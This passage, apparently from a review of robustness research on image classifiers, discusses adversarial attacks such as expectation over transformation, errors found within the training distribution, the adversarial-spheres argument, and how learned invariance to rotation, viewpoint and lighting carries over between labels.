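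Athalye and colleagues introduced a method for this called expectation over transformation. An ordinary targeted attack raises the probability of a wrong label $y'$ for one image. Their attack raises its average log-probability over a distribution $T$ of transformations:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y' \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'), t(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the original, $x'$ is the altered version, and $d$ measures how different they look after the transformation $t$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search avoids visible changes. At each step, the attack draws new transformations at random and follows the gradient averaged over them.

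For a flat picture, $t$ can rotate, shift or resize the picture, change its brightness, or add noise. For a solid object, $x$ is the texture (the colours on its surface), and $t$ renders the object in a random pose in front of a random background. In a fixed pose, each pixel of the render is a weighted sum of texture colours plus a constant, so $t(x) = Mx + b$. The gradient is then easy to compute once the renderer has supplied $M$ and $b$ for that pose.

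Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with 1,000 2D images and with 200 textures for ten 3D models, choosing the target labels at random. They also 3D-printed two objects, a turtle with the target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso", and photographed each 100 times from many angles.

| What the attack altered | Target label | Correct label | Correct label without the attack |
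|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pictures, randomly transformed | 96.4% | 0.9% | 70.0% |
| Rendered objects, in any rotation | 83.4% | 1.1% | 68.8% |
| Printed turtle | 82% | 2% | 100% |
| Printed baseball | 59% | 10% | 100% |

The last column gives the control, an unpainted turtle, which the network recognised from every angle tested. The network almost never recognised the painted turtle. The two were seen from a similar range of views and differed only in colour, so unusual views cannot have caused the errors, and ordinary changes of view rarely correct them. In terms of the equation, the attack changed the object $o$ and left the viewing conditions $v$ free to vary.

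Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to survive a wider range of transformations, which supports the early results on self-driving cars. By their measure of visible difference, the changes to rendered objects were about 100 times as large as those to flat pictures, and some were easy to see. The textures on the rendered objects therefore don't fit the original puzzle, which was about tiny perturbations. The flat pictures come closer, because their much smaller changes still survived rotations of up to 22.5 degrees in either direction.

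Ruling out the viewpoint as the cause does not establish a label-level failure, because the painted turtle is unlike any turtle in the training photographs. The labels that the network produced instead of the target label are some evidence of such a failure. After "rifle", its most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and it often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". An arbitrary flaw at a single point of the decision boundary would be less likely to produce such related labels from so many angles. The turtle's texture seems to contain patterns that the network associates with guns in general.

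The method still works against some recent systems. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, used it to design a texture for a mustard bottle that misleads a robot controller that uses a camera on the robot's wrist. The controller is supposed to reach for a soup can, but the texture makes it move the robot towards the bottle, even as the robot's movement changes the camera's view.

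## Misclassification within the viewing conditions of training

An unusual viewpoint can explain an error only if training included few views like it. This is true of an overturned bus, and Alcorn and colleagues treated such poses as inputs from outside the training distribution. If this explanation is right, a network trained on every kind of view should not make these errors. Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*, tested this by searching for errors within the range of views and lighting on which they had trained their networks. They found an error close to most of the views they started from. Missing views therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but how much more the result shows depends on how accurate the networks were before the attack.

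### A training set without rare views

ImageNet's photographs came from the internet, so nobody can say exactly which images belong to its training distribution. Madan and colleagues rendered their own images and drew each camera and light setting from a known range. A view is in their training distribution if all its settings fall within these ranges.

They took 40 3D models in each of 11 categories, including chairs, guitars and pistols, from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D shapes. They rendered each model under 1,000 random camera and lighting settings, for a total of 440,000 images. Ten numbers describe the camera: three for its position, three for the point it looks at, three for which way is up, and one for its field of view. Eleven more describe each light's position, direction, size and colour, and each scene had one to four lights. The camera could be 0.5 to 8 units from the centre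 of the scene, in any direction.

Every object has the same plain material and the same background, and the camera and light settings do not depend on the category. The network therefore has to use shape to predict the label.

Some test views may be far from any training view, even though no kind of view is rare in this training set. A grid with only two values for each of the ten camera settings has 1,024 points, so 1,000 images of an object cover the camera settings about as densely as that grid. The same images must also cover changes in lighting. The network must therefore fill in large gaps between the views it has seen. Errors in those gaps occur under familiar conditions, but they could still come from seeing too few views.

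### How CMA-Search works

Madan and colleagues looked for errors with CMA-Search, named after covariance matrix adaptation, a method that improves a set of guesses by trial and error. The search starts from the camera settings $x_0$ of a correctly classified view and repeats these steps:

1. Draw several candidate settings from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$. In the first round, $\mu = x_0$ and $C$ is the identity matrix, which gives no direction priority. Reject candidates outside the training range.
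2. Render each candidate and record the network's label and the probability it assigns to the correct one.
3. If the network mislabels a candidate, stop and return that view.
4. Otherwise, rank the candidates from the lowest probability to the highest. Move $\mu$ towards the lowest and reshape $C$ so that the next round explores the directions in which they lie.

If the search hasn't succeeded after 15 rounds, it stops. A search over lighting works the same way but changes the light settings instead of the camera.

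This method needs no gradients. Madan and colleagues had tried gradient descent with a renderer that supplies them, but they struggled to find errors this way, which they attributed to the small number of settings. Another possible reason is that the loss can jump as a scene changes. *Adversarial Robustness in Discontinuous Spaces via Alternating Sampling Descent* (Venkatesh, 2023) presents an attack for such cases that alternates the same kind of sampling with steps of projected gradient descent.

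CMA-Search does not reward candidates for being close to the starting view. The search stays nearby only because it starts there and runs for few rounds. The attack rate is therefore not measured within a fixed limit on how far the view can change, and there may be errors closer to the starting view than the ones the search returns.

### Errors near most correctly classified views

The table shows results for seven networks. "New objects" are ten additional 3D models per category, rendered under the same range of conditions. The average change is the distance between the starting view and the misclassified view, as a percentage of the range of the settings. Anti-aliased and truly shift-invariant networks are designed to give the same answer when the whole image shifts horizontally or vertically. ViT and the two versions of DeiT are transformers.

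| Network | Accuracy, training objects | Accuracy, new objects | Attack rate, camera | Average change | Attack rate, lighting | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 70% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pre-trained | 76% | 70% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased | 82% | 74% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly shift-invariant | 80% | 72% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
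| ViT | 58% | 59% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeiT | 63% | 64% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 65% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

Each attack rate comes from ten runs of 20 starting views. If those are 200 separate views, the 71% rate for ResNet18 is uncertain by about six percentage points either way, and the gap between the two shift-invariant designs could be due to chance.

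New objects lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points in the first four networks and not at all in the transformers. Most errors therefore aren't caused by unfamiliar objects. ResNet18 misclassified a quarter of new views even when it had trained on the object.

Camera positions span 16 units from one side of the scene to the other, so a change of 1.83% is about 0.3 units. Moving 0.3 units sideways turns the view by about ten degrees when the camera is 1.7 units from the object, but by only two degrees at the maximum distance of 8 units. Madan and colleagues printed the camera positions for four pairs of views. The camera moves one to four degrees around the centre of the scene in three pairs, and twelve degrees in the other. These changes of view are small, but a person could easily see some of them.

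Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2021), in *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting fool both CNNs and Transformers*, compared moving the camera with shifting the image. On shifted images, an anti-aliased network had 90% accuracy and a truly shift-invariant network had 96%, compared with 82% for ResNet18. A search over camera positions still found errors for about half of the views these two networks had classified correctly. Moving a camera reveals some surfaces and hides others, which shifting an image never does, so building in invariance to image shifts did not make the networks invariant to camera movement.

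They also plotted where the errors lay and found no range of camera positions, directions or fields of view where the networks did especially badly. People have more trouble with upside-down objects and unusual viewpoints, and the network that Alcorn and colleagues tested recognised vehicles mainly in common poses. This weakness seems to disappear when training covers all poses equally, although errors still occur everywhere. However, the plots show one property of the camera at a time, so they would not reveal a difficult combination, such as a distant camera with a wide field of view, which makes the object small.

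### Versions of the paper and tests on photographs

The title and some of the contents of Madan and colleagues' paper have changed since 2021, and it has also circulated as *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*. The 2021 version gives the same camera attack rates as the table above, but lower lighting rates for every network, such as 33% instead of 42% for ResNet18. It also gives upper limits for the changes, such as 3.6% for camera position, where the table gives averages. Its abstract gives 11.6% as the limit for lighting, but its main text gives 11.6% for the point the camera looks at and 5% for the position of the light. It does not include the theory about class boundaries discussed below.

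To test photographs, Madan and colleagues used a model that takes a single ImageNet picture and generates the view from a slightly different camera position. They ran CMA-Search on these generated views and found errors in both ResNet18 and CLIP, such as classifying a macaque as a baboon and a tractor as a lawn mower. They left out blurry views and showed examples instead of attack rates, so the test establishes only that such errors exist. They also cannot be sure that the generated views belong to ImageNet's training distribution. In the published version, they report that the findings extend to Co3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from many angles. Co3D's views are real rather than generated, but their exact distribution is also unknown.

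### How much ordinary accuracy explains

A network with 75% accuracy is wrong about a quarter of random views before any search begins. Suppose that each view near the starting point had the same one-in-four chance of being misclassified, independently of all the others. The chance of finding at least one error in five tries would be

$$1 - 0.75^5 = 0.76,$$

which is higher than the 71% that CMA-Search achieved. The search had far more than five tries. With ten candidates in each round, it could test 150 views.

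However, nearby views are not independent. A small camera movement changes the picture only slightly and usually has little effect on the network's output, so a view very close to a correctly classified one has much more than a 75% chance of being classified correctly. Accuracy also differs between objects. Suppose a network correctly classifies every view of half the objects and half the views of the rest. Its accuracy is 75%, but two-thirds of its correctly classified views show objects it never misclassifies, so a search confined to the starting object could not have an attack rate above one-third. An attack rate of 71% rules out this extreme case and shows that the errors are spread over many objects.

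The attack rates still follow ordinary accuracy closely. If accuracy is $A$, four independent tries would find an error with probability $1 - A^4$. Four is the whole number that best fits these results and has no other significance.

| Network | Accuracy | Attack rate, camera | Four independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 68% |
| ResNet18, pre-trained | 76% | 58% | 67% |
| Anti-aliased | 82% | 45% | 55% |
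| Truly shift-invariant | 80% | 53% | 59% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 89% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 84% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 83% |

The simple formula comes within ten points of every attack rate, so the transformers may look more fragile mainly because they were less accurate on this task. Pre-training is the clearest exception, as it raised ResNet18's accuracy by only one point but lowered its attack rate by 13 points. With 200 starting views per network, chance would rarely produce a drop that large.

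A useful control for CMA-Search would be a random search that starts from the same views and tests the same number of candidates within the same distance. If it found errors about as often, the errors would be ordinary test errors that happen to lie near the starting views. If CMA-Search found many more, the errors would lie in small regions that random testing misses, as adversarial pixel changes do. Alcorn and colleagues found that random search over poses was nearly as successful as their own search, but their poses were not confined to the training distribution.

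It would also help to measure how the error rate rises with distance from a correctly classified view, and to test human viewers, as Ho and colleagues did, since a knife seen end-on may be as hard for a person to recognise as for a network.

### Two classes that are easy to separate

A more accurate network gives a cleaner test because random errors are rare. Madan and colleagues used artificial data in which each input was a list of $N$ numbers, each drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. They trained small networks on different amounts of this data. The networks they attacked had over 99% accuracy on new inputs, except in two cases where the training set was too small. They ran CMA-Search for up to 1,500 rounds to look for an error within the same ranges.

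The attack rate stayed close to 1 until the training sets became very large. The training set size at which it began to fall grew exponentially with $N$. Adding the errors to the training set, as in adversarial training, did not eliminate them. Even networks trained on inputs of five numbers were vulnerable.

Accuracy above 99% makes this stronger evidence than the rendered objects provide, but the search could still be finding baseline errors. With ten candidates per round, 1,500 rounds allow 15,000 tries. If errors were independent, that many tries would find at least one error 78% of the time, even in a network that is wrong about only one input in 10,000. The comparison with random search therefore matters here too.

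These errors cannot come from difficult data. The average of the $N$ numbers is never above 10 for one class and never below 20 for the other, so a rule that compares the average with 15 is right about every possible input. The network could have learned this rule, or many others like it, but it learned one that makes a few mistakes.

Madan and colleagues took one robust network, trained on 100,000 inputs of 20 numbers each, and repeated its training while varying one source of randomness at a time. Whether the network resisted the search depended strongly on its random starting weights, so the same training data can produce either a robust network or a fragile one.

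### Errors close to every point on a sphere

Madan and colleagues explain their results with what they call the ground-truth boundary theory, which holds that high-dimensional data lie close to the true boundary between classes. They add that the number of places where one class changes to another grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. A random training example is therefore unlikely to fall near any particular one of them, so the network has few examples to learn from there.

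The idea that small error rates can put errors close to almost all the data goes back to *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), in which Gilmer and colleagues studied a problem simple enough for a proof. The two classes are concentric spheres in $n$ dimensions. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives the radii as 1.0 and 1.3 and notes that the classes are perfectly separable. All the data lie close to the boundary in the sense that every point is only 0.15 from the surface halfway between the spheres, while two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart.

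Let $E$ be the set of points that a classifier gets wrong, and $\mu(E)$ the chance that a random data point is one of them. Gilmer and colleagues compare this error rate with the average distance to the nearest error,

$$d(E) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,d(x, E)\,\big].$$

Adversarial examples are puzzling because $\mu(E)$ and $d(E)$ can both be small. On a sphere, both must be small if there are any errors and $n$ is large.

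To see why, put all the errors on the inner sphere into a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. Any single coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 has an approximately normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. A cap that starts at $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ therefore contains a fraction $1-\Phi(\alpha)$ of the points, where $\Phi(\alpha)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $\alpha$. Most points have a coordinate near zero, so their distance to the cap is roughly

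$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The isoperimetric inequality on the sphere implies that, of all error sets with the same $\mu(E)$, a cap has the fewest points within any given distance of it. Any other error set of that measure is therefore at least as close to the data on average.

With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, $\alpha$ is 2.33 and the average distance is about 0.10. Reducing the error rate 10,000-fold, to one in a million, raises $\alpha$ to only 4.75 and puts errors about twice as far away, at 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that for this dataset, the only way to make a classifier much more robust is to reduce its test error. These errors lie on the sphere itself, so they are inside the data distribution, as in Madan and colleagues' experiments.

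The proof requires that the classifier makes some errors, but does not explain why it makes them. A rule that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 makes none, and an attacker would have to move a point by 0.15 to fool it.

A learning method can also find a robust rule from examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes one that links two points if they are closer than a set distance. For spheres of radius 1.0 and 1.3, two inner points are typically 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer point 1.64, and two outer points 1.84. A threshold slightly above 1.41 therefore links nearly all the inner points to one another and leaves the outer points isolated. The method classifies a new point by checking whether it has links. It makes almost no errors on ordinary or adversarial inputs, even with a modest amount of training data. According to the paper, Gilmer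 and colleagues found it extremely difficult to train standard networks to be robust on the spheres in high dimensions. The difficulty therefore comes from how standard networks learn, not only from the spheres.

Photographs also differ from points spread evenly over a sphere. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, they may lie closer to a structured manifold, and the sphere result alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

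### A difficult boundary or a badly learned one

A competing theory is that the errors come from the boundary the network learns. Many boundaries fit the same training data, and training may produce one that passes needlessly close to the data or bends unnecessarily. Better regularisation, meaning any pressure during training towards smoother or simpler rules, would then remove the errors without more data. Under the true-boundary theory, errors should occur only near the places where the classes really meet, whereas a badly regularised boundary could produce them anywhere.

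The artificial data let Madan and colleagues locate the errors. They plotted flat slices through the input space, with one axis running from a correctly classified input towards a misclassified one and the other in a random perpendicular direction. They coloured correctly classified inputs, misclassified inputs and points outside the distribution differently, and took the results to support the true-boundary theory.

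The distances between the two classes fit that theory poorly. With 20 numbers per input, two inputs of the same class are typically about 37 units apart, while the boundary at an average of 15 is about 67 units from a typical input of the lower class. On the spheres, the boundary is roughly nine times closer than a typical point of the same class, but here it is nearly twice as far away. When there are many dimensions, almost every input lies near the edge of its own class's range. With 100 numbers, the chance that at least one of them is within 0.5 of a limit is 99.4%. The training data ends at that edge, but the label does not change there. Errors near the edge suggest that the network had too few examples there to learn the right answer, and the importance of the starting weights suggests that the learned boundary depended partly on chance.

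The evidence from rendered objects is weaker still, because no one can draw the true boundary between pictures of chairs and pictures of tables. Madan and colleagues say this is why they could not make the same plots for images. They still count the image results as support for the true-boundary theory, because the errors lie inside the training distribution. Such errors are evidence against explanations based on a difference between training and test data, but a badly regularised boundary can also produce them.

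The camera search also raises a problem for the theory, because the true label never changes within the search space. The search moves the camera around one object, and a chair remains a chair from every position. A true boundary could be nearby only in the space of pictures, if a slightly different picture could show a table. This may happen when a view hides most of the object, but such views should cluster at certain camera positions, and Madan and colleagues found no such pattern.

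The argument from high dimensions is also weak when the search varies only the camera's three position coordinates, as CMA-Search can. In three dimensions, a small set of errors need not be close to most points. Finding errors near most views is less surprising when a quarter of all views are misclassified.

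## Whether invariance learned on some labels carries over to others

Madan and colleagues searched for errors within the training conditions, using networks that had seen every training object under the full range of cameras and lights. Ordinary photo collections cover these conditions much less evenly, like the earlier example of badgers photographed only in daylight. A network that can't apply what it learns about lighting from other labels needs varied pictures of every label, and even a very large dataset may not have enough of them for most labels.

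### A grid of labels and viewing conditions

Suppose we sort images into a grid, with a row for each label and a column for each viewing condition, so that one cell contains buses seen from above. An experimenter can leave some cells out of training and test the network on them, and the choice of cells determines what the test measures.

| Missing from training | Example | What a correct answer requires |
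|---|---|---|
| A single cell | Buses from above, though training includes buses from other directions and other vehicles from above | Combining a known label with a known condition |
| Most of a row | Buses from every direction except the front | Applying an invariance learned on other labels |
| A whole row | All pictures of buses | Applying an invariance to a new kind of object |
| A whole column | All pictures taken from above | Coping with a condition that no label has shown |

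A network that has never trained on buses has no output for "bus", so a whole-row test, which leaves out one label entirely, has to compare the network's internal responses to different pictures rather than check which label it outputs. A whole-column test leaves out one viewing condition for every label, so it gives little information about transfer between labels. Alcorn and colleagues' test with overturned vehicles comes close to a whole-column test.

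Leaving out a cell also gives the network a misleading cue. If no bus appears from above in training, the network can learn to rule out "bus" for every picture taken from above. Doing so adds no training mistakes, and it can lower the training loss wherever shape leaves some doubt about the label. But the network then fails the test completely. The training data therefore somewhat favour a network that fails the test over one that passes.

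### Missing combinations of category and viewpoint

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan and a partly different team built such grids from several datasets. One contained photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, in six categories and from six directions. Another contained rendered street scenes with five car models, from five ranges of direction between front and side. The team left out one cell in each row and column, so every category and every direction still appeared in training. From the remaining cells they built training sets of equal size that covered more and more combinations. They trained networks from scratch on these sets to name both the category and the direction.

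As the training sets covered more combinations, the networks did much better on the missing ones. They did somewhat worse on the familiar ones, which had fewer images each. The total number of images stayed the same, so extra data cannot explain the improvement. Covering more combinations also makes it more likely that training includes a view close to the missing one, so the team ran a control that began with the closest directions and added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy on the missing combinations still rose.

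The scores are geometric means of the accuracies on two tasks, category and direction. Accuracy on each task alone did not always rise steadily, which slightly weakens the result as evidence about labels.

The design of the network also mattered. Two separate networks, one for category and one for direction, did far better on missing combinations than a single network that shared most of its layers between the tasks, even when the separate networks had an eighth as many neurons. On familiar combinations, the shared network did as well or slightly better. The team thinks separate networks do better on missing combinations because each can discard whatever its own task does not need. A related reason, suggested by the misleading cue, is that a shared network has to work out the direction anyway and can easily use it to rule out categories.

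To look for a mechanism, the team scored each neuron in the last convolutional layer. For a neuron that responds most to one category, let $\hat a$ be its average activity for that category, $\bar a$ its average activity for the others, and $a_j$ its activity for the preferred category seen from direction $j$, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its selectivity and invariance are

$$S = \frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}, \qquad I = 1 - \big(\max_j a_j - \min_j a_j\big),$$

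and its specialisation is $\sqrt{S \cdot I}$. A neuron that averages 0.8 for buses and 0.2 for everything else, and varies between 0.6 and 1 as the bus turns, scores 0.6 on all three measures. Specialisation rose as training covered more combinations, and it was higher in the separate networks. It therefore went along with success on the missing combinations, though a correlation does not establish that it caused the success.

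Some of the invariance came from the architecture. When the team removed the final pooling step, which combines responses from across the image, the network could no longer recognise handwritten digits in the missing combinations of digit and position.

### Labels with few training images

Real datasets more often have classes with very few images than combinations of class and viewing condition with none. Zhou and colleagues recreated this imbalance in Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They removed images until 7,864 remained, with 4,828 in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. They randomly altered each image by rotating it, changing its background brightness, or making its strokes thicker or thinner, depending on the dataset. Every class received the same mixture of changes, so the change gave no systematic clue to the label. They repeated the experiment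 with 30 different orderings of the classes from largest to smallest, so the results do not depend on some characters being harder than others.

The networks were much less invariant on the smaller classes. A common remedy for uneven classes is to draw images from each class equally often. Zhou and colleagues did this in the later part of training, and the networks became more invariant overall, but they were still much less invariant on small classes than on large ones. Drawing from a small class more often repeats the same few images. If all five examples of a character lean to the left, showing them a thousand times does not teach the network what the character looks like upright.

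Small classes also contain less varied handwriting, which could explain the gap by itself. Zhou and colleagues therefore built datasets in which every class had the same number of original characters, and larger classes differed only in having more altered versions of them. The trend was the same, so the gap came mainly from how many altered versions the network had seen. However, they measured how much the network's answers change, and answers may also change more for a class the network has learned badly in other ways.

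To fix this, they learned the changes and applied them to the small classes. They trained a generative model to turn one training image into varied versions of itself, without giving it the class. While training the classifier, they used this model to alter some of the images and kept the labels the same. The table gives average accuracy across classes. In both columns, classes were drawn equally often.

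| Dataset | Without generated versions | With generated versions |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, varied background | 42.2% | 50.0% |
| Characters, varied stroke thickness | 39.5% | 49.2% |
| German traffic signs | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven classes | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100, uneven classes | 41.0% | 42.7% |
| TinyImageNet, uneven classes | 17.0% | 17.4% |

The generative model produced varied versions even of characters from the smallest class, so the training set contained the information needed to fill the gaps, but ordinary training had not applied it across labels.

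Better transfer of invariance may not account for all of the gain. On the characters with varied backgrounds, the generated versions gave higher accuracy than the true background changes did (44.2%), so the model had probably learned other useful variation. On the CIFAR datasets, RandAugment, a standard set of automatic image changes, gave higher accuracy than the generated versions with the same training loss, at 78.8% and 45.5%. The generated versions were also imperfect and could lower accuracy on large classes, so Zhou and colleagues normally used them only for small ones. They found no improvement on iNaturalist, a much larger collection with 8,142 species. They did not test the remedy on rotated characters because they knew of no model of this type that could learn rotation.

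### When the change gives away the label

Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, studied a more extreme case in which the training pictures for some labels are never altered. They trained networks to recognise 388 people from photographs of their faces. For some people, half the training pictures were blurred, rotated or altered in some other way, while for the rest, every training picture was normal. They then tested whether the networks could recognise altered pictures of the second group. They did this for 12 kinds of alteration, four of which they also tested on ImageNet.

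When only a few people had altered training pictures, the network recognised new altered pictures of those people almost perfectly, better than when everyone had altered training pictures. With so few people, the alteration itself seems to have identified them. Zaidi and colleagues found that when the network misidentified altered pictures of other people, it usually mistook them for one of those few. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's network made the same kind of mistake when it used poor image quality as a sign of glasses. Uneven coverage of viewing conditions can thus cause a label-level failure, because the network learns the condition as part of the label.

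The networks recognised the second group better as more of the other people appeared in altered form, but the size of the improvement depended on the alteration. Invariance to colour changes carried over after the networks had seen only a few people altered, probably because they could already cope with such changes. Invariance to blurring and filtering also carried over well. Invariance to rotations of 90 or 180 degrees hardly carried over, and accuracy rose by only a few percent even when the largest number of people were shown rotated. Zaidi and colleagues point out that blurring acts on each small patch of the picture, while rotation rearranges the whole object.

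The kind of label also mattered. For blur, filtering and noise, accuracy rose steadily with each additional person in the face dataset, but in ImageNet each additional category raised it by less. Faces resemble one another far more than ImageNet's categories do, which may make it easier for the network to apply what it has learned from one face to another.

Zaidi and colleagues also measured how much each neuron's activity $f$ changed between a picture $x$ and its altered version $T(x)$:

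$$h(x) = 1 - \left|\frac{f(T(x)) - f(x)}{f(T(x)) + f(x)}\right|.$$

A neuron with activity 0.9 for a sharp picture and 0.3 for a blurred one has an invariance score of 0.5. Only neurons that respond to the picture are counted, because a silent neuron is trivially invariant. The scores predicted accuracy on people whose training pictures were all unaltered, but not on people whose training pictures included altered ones. High accuracy under varied conditions therefore does not prove invariance, because a network can recognise both versions of a familiar face without responding to them in the same way.

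### Objects seen from only some orientations

Turning an object in three dimensions is a harder test than rotating its picture. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, trained networks to tell apart 50 individual objects, such as 50 aeroplanes. Between 10 and 40 of them appeared in every orientation. The others appeared with a full range of rotation about one axis but only a narrow range about the other two. Both groups had 4,000 images per object.

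With more fully seen objects, the networks got better at recognising the partly seen ones in new orientations. Cooper and colleagues mapped accuracy over all orientations instead of averaging it, and found that the gains were concentrated in certain regions. They could predict the pattern from three properties of a new orientation:

- how small a turn separates it from an orientation that the network saw in training;
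- how close that turn is to a rotation in the plane of the picture, like turning a photograph on a table;
- whether the object's outline matches one from training, as an aeroplane's does from above and below.

The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was above 0.8 in every experiment. As the number of fully seen objects grew, rotation in the plane became a better predictor and the size of the turn a worse one. The extra objects therefore mainly helped the networks recognise rotated versions of views they already knew. In orientations to which this model predicted the networks would not generalise, accuracy was at or below the 2% expected from guessing. We would expect accuracy below chance if the networks had learned to rule out the partly seen objects in those orientations.

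The pattern held for cars and for asymmetric figures made of blocks. It also held when the fully seen objects were aeroplanes and the partly seen ones were block figures, so the two groups need not belong to the same category. Transformers and two other types of network gave similar results to ResNet-18.

Cooper and colleagues compared each neuron's activity for familiar and new orientations of the same object, using a score like the one for blurred faces. Accuracy on partly seen objects was higher when invariance was higher, and invariance was clearly higher in the orientations that the networks could handle. Invariance for partly seen objects closely followed invariance for fully seen ones. They propose that a neuron learns to detect, say, an engine in many orientations from the fully seen aeroplanes, and then also responds to the engines of partly seen aeroplanes. For fully seen objects,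 accuracy was close to perfect whether or not the neurons were invariant, which agrees with what Zaidi and colleagues found for faces.

### Objects from new classes

In *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) trained seven standard networks on ten classes of rendered objects, including buses, bottles and tables, with 250 objects in each class. Each network saw one kind of change: position, size, rotation in the plane, brightness, contrast or viewpoint. The test used objects from ten classes left out of training, such as chairs and guitars.

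The networks had no labels for these objects, so Biscione and Bowers used a matching task. They gave a network a target object and five candidates, one of which was the same object after another random change. They checked whether the network's internal response to the target was most similar to its response to the correct candidate. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The networks were right about 90% of the time for every change except viewpoint, where they scored about 70%. For viewpoint changes in photographs of real objects, they scored about 60%.

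They also varied the number of training objects per class from 5 (50 objects in total) to 500 and found no effect on the results for new classes. Networks trained without the changes did not improve consistently when they saw more objects, so the benefit came from seeing objects change.

The matching task is much easier than naming an object. The candidates came at random from ten classes, so most of the wrong ones were from a different class than the target, and a network that could not tell two similar chairs apart might still do well. The objects also had no surface texture and a plain background.

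In another experiment, Biscione and Bowers trained a network to judge whether two pictures showed the same object, without giving it class names. On new classes, it was right 83% of the time for changes of viewpoint and 95% to 99% of the time for the other changes. Guessing would give 50%, and a network trained on unchanged objects scored close to that. A network can therefore learn an invariance that carries over to new objects without being given class names.

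Training with one kind of change did not help with the others, except that training with brightness changes helped with contrast, and vice versa. Biscione and Bowers also warn that a network may lose an invariance if it is later trained to name new classes from unchanged pictures, so they compared internal responses instead of retraining the networks.

### Why the results differ

Some changes carry over much more easily than others, and the studies mostly agree on which.

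| Study | What training showed of the tested labels | Carried over well | Carried over poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaidi and colleagues | Unaltered pictures only | Colour, blur, filtering | Rotation in the plane |
| Cooper and colleagues | A limited set of orientations | Rotation in the plane | Most other rotations |
| Biscione and Bowers | Nothing | Position, size, rotation in the plane, brightness, contrast | Viewpoint |

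Rotation in the plane is the exception, and the misleading cue may partly explain why. In the face experiment, some people had only ever appeared upright, so rotation was evidence that a face was not theirs. Biscione and Bowers avoided this cue because they rotated every training object and never asked the networks to name new ones. But the cue was also present for the partly seen aeroplanes, which the networks did recognise after rotation in the plane. The amount of data may also matter, since each aeroplane had 4,000 images and each person had about 130 photographs. Faces may also be harder to tell apart.

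The results also seem to conflict on how many fully seen objects a network needs. Having more of them helped with both faces and aeroplanes, yet 50 were enough in the matching task. In the face and aeroplane experiments, the total number of labels was fixed, so raising the number of fully seen labels also raised their share. In the matching experiment, every training object appeared in changed form, so the share was already 100%. The share may matter more than the number, because a higher share leaves fewer labels that the network can link with a particular condition.

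Five examples per class were far too few for the Japanese characters but enough for the rendered objects. Each character image had one fixed change, so a class of five offered only five versions, whereas each rendered object appeared in many versions during training. This agrees with the control experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which invariance depended on the variety of changes, not the number of originals.

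Theory also gives a reason to expect limits. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) analysed a problem in which some classes include every step of a repeating transformation, such as rotation in equal steps, and others include only some of the steps. They studied infinitely wide networks, which behave like simpler methods that classify by measuring the similarity between inputs. Such a network classifies the missing steps correctly only if the local structure of the data outweighs the structure created by the transformation, under the similarity measure set by the architecture. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries not built into their architecture.

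That conclusion fits the failures on most three-dimensional rotations. It fits less well with the matching task, where ordinary networks learned invariances that held for new classes. The infinite-width theory may leave out part of what happens in real networks, whose neurons learn new features during training. But matching is also less demanding than naming, so success at it does not directly contradict the theory.

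### Pre-trained models

Most of these networks were trained from scratch on small datasets, and pretraining on a large, varied dataset might give them the invariance they lack. Cooper and colleagues tested this by taking a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and training it on their aeroplane images. The pattern of success and failure hardly changed. ImageNet has few views of overturned aeroplanes, and ResNet-18 is small, so the result doesn't establish whether pretraining would help larger models. Their paper also cites studies, some as recent as 2025, in which networks trained on millions of images still did poorly on objects in new orientations.

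Newer models are also becoming easier to test. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) provides 30 sets of images based on psychology experiments. One set changes the position, size and rotation of line drawings, and another shows photographed objects from different viewpoints. Earlier findings on how pre-training affects recognition of transformed objects are complex, according to Biscione and colleagues.

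### From natural changes to adversarial examples

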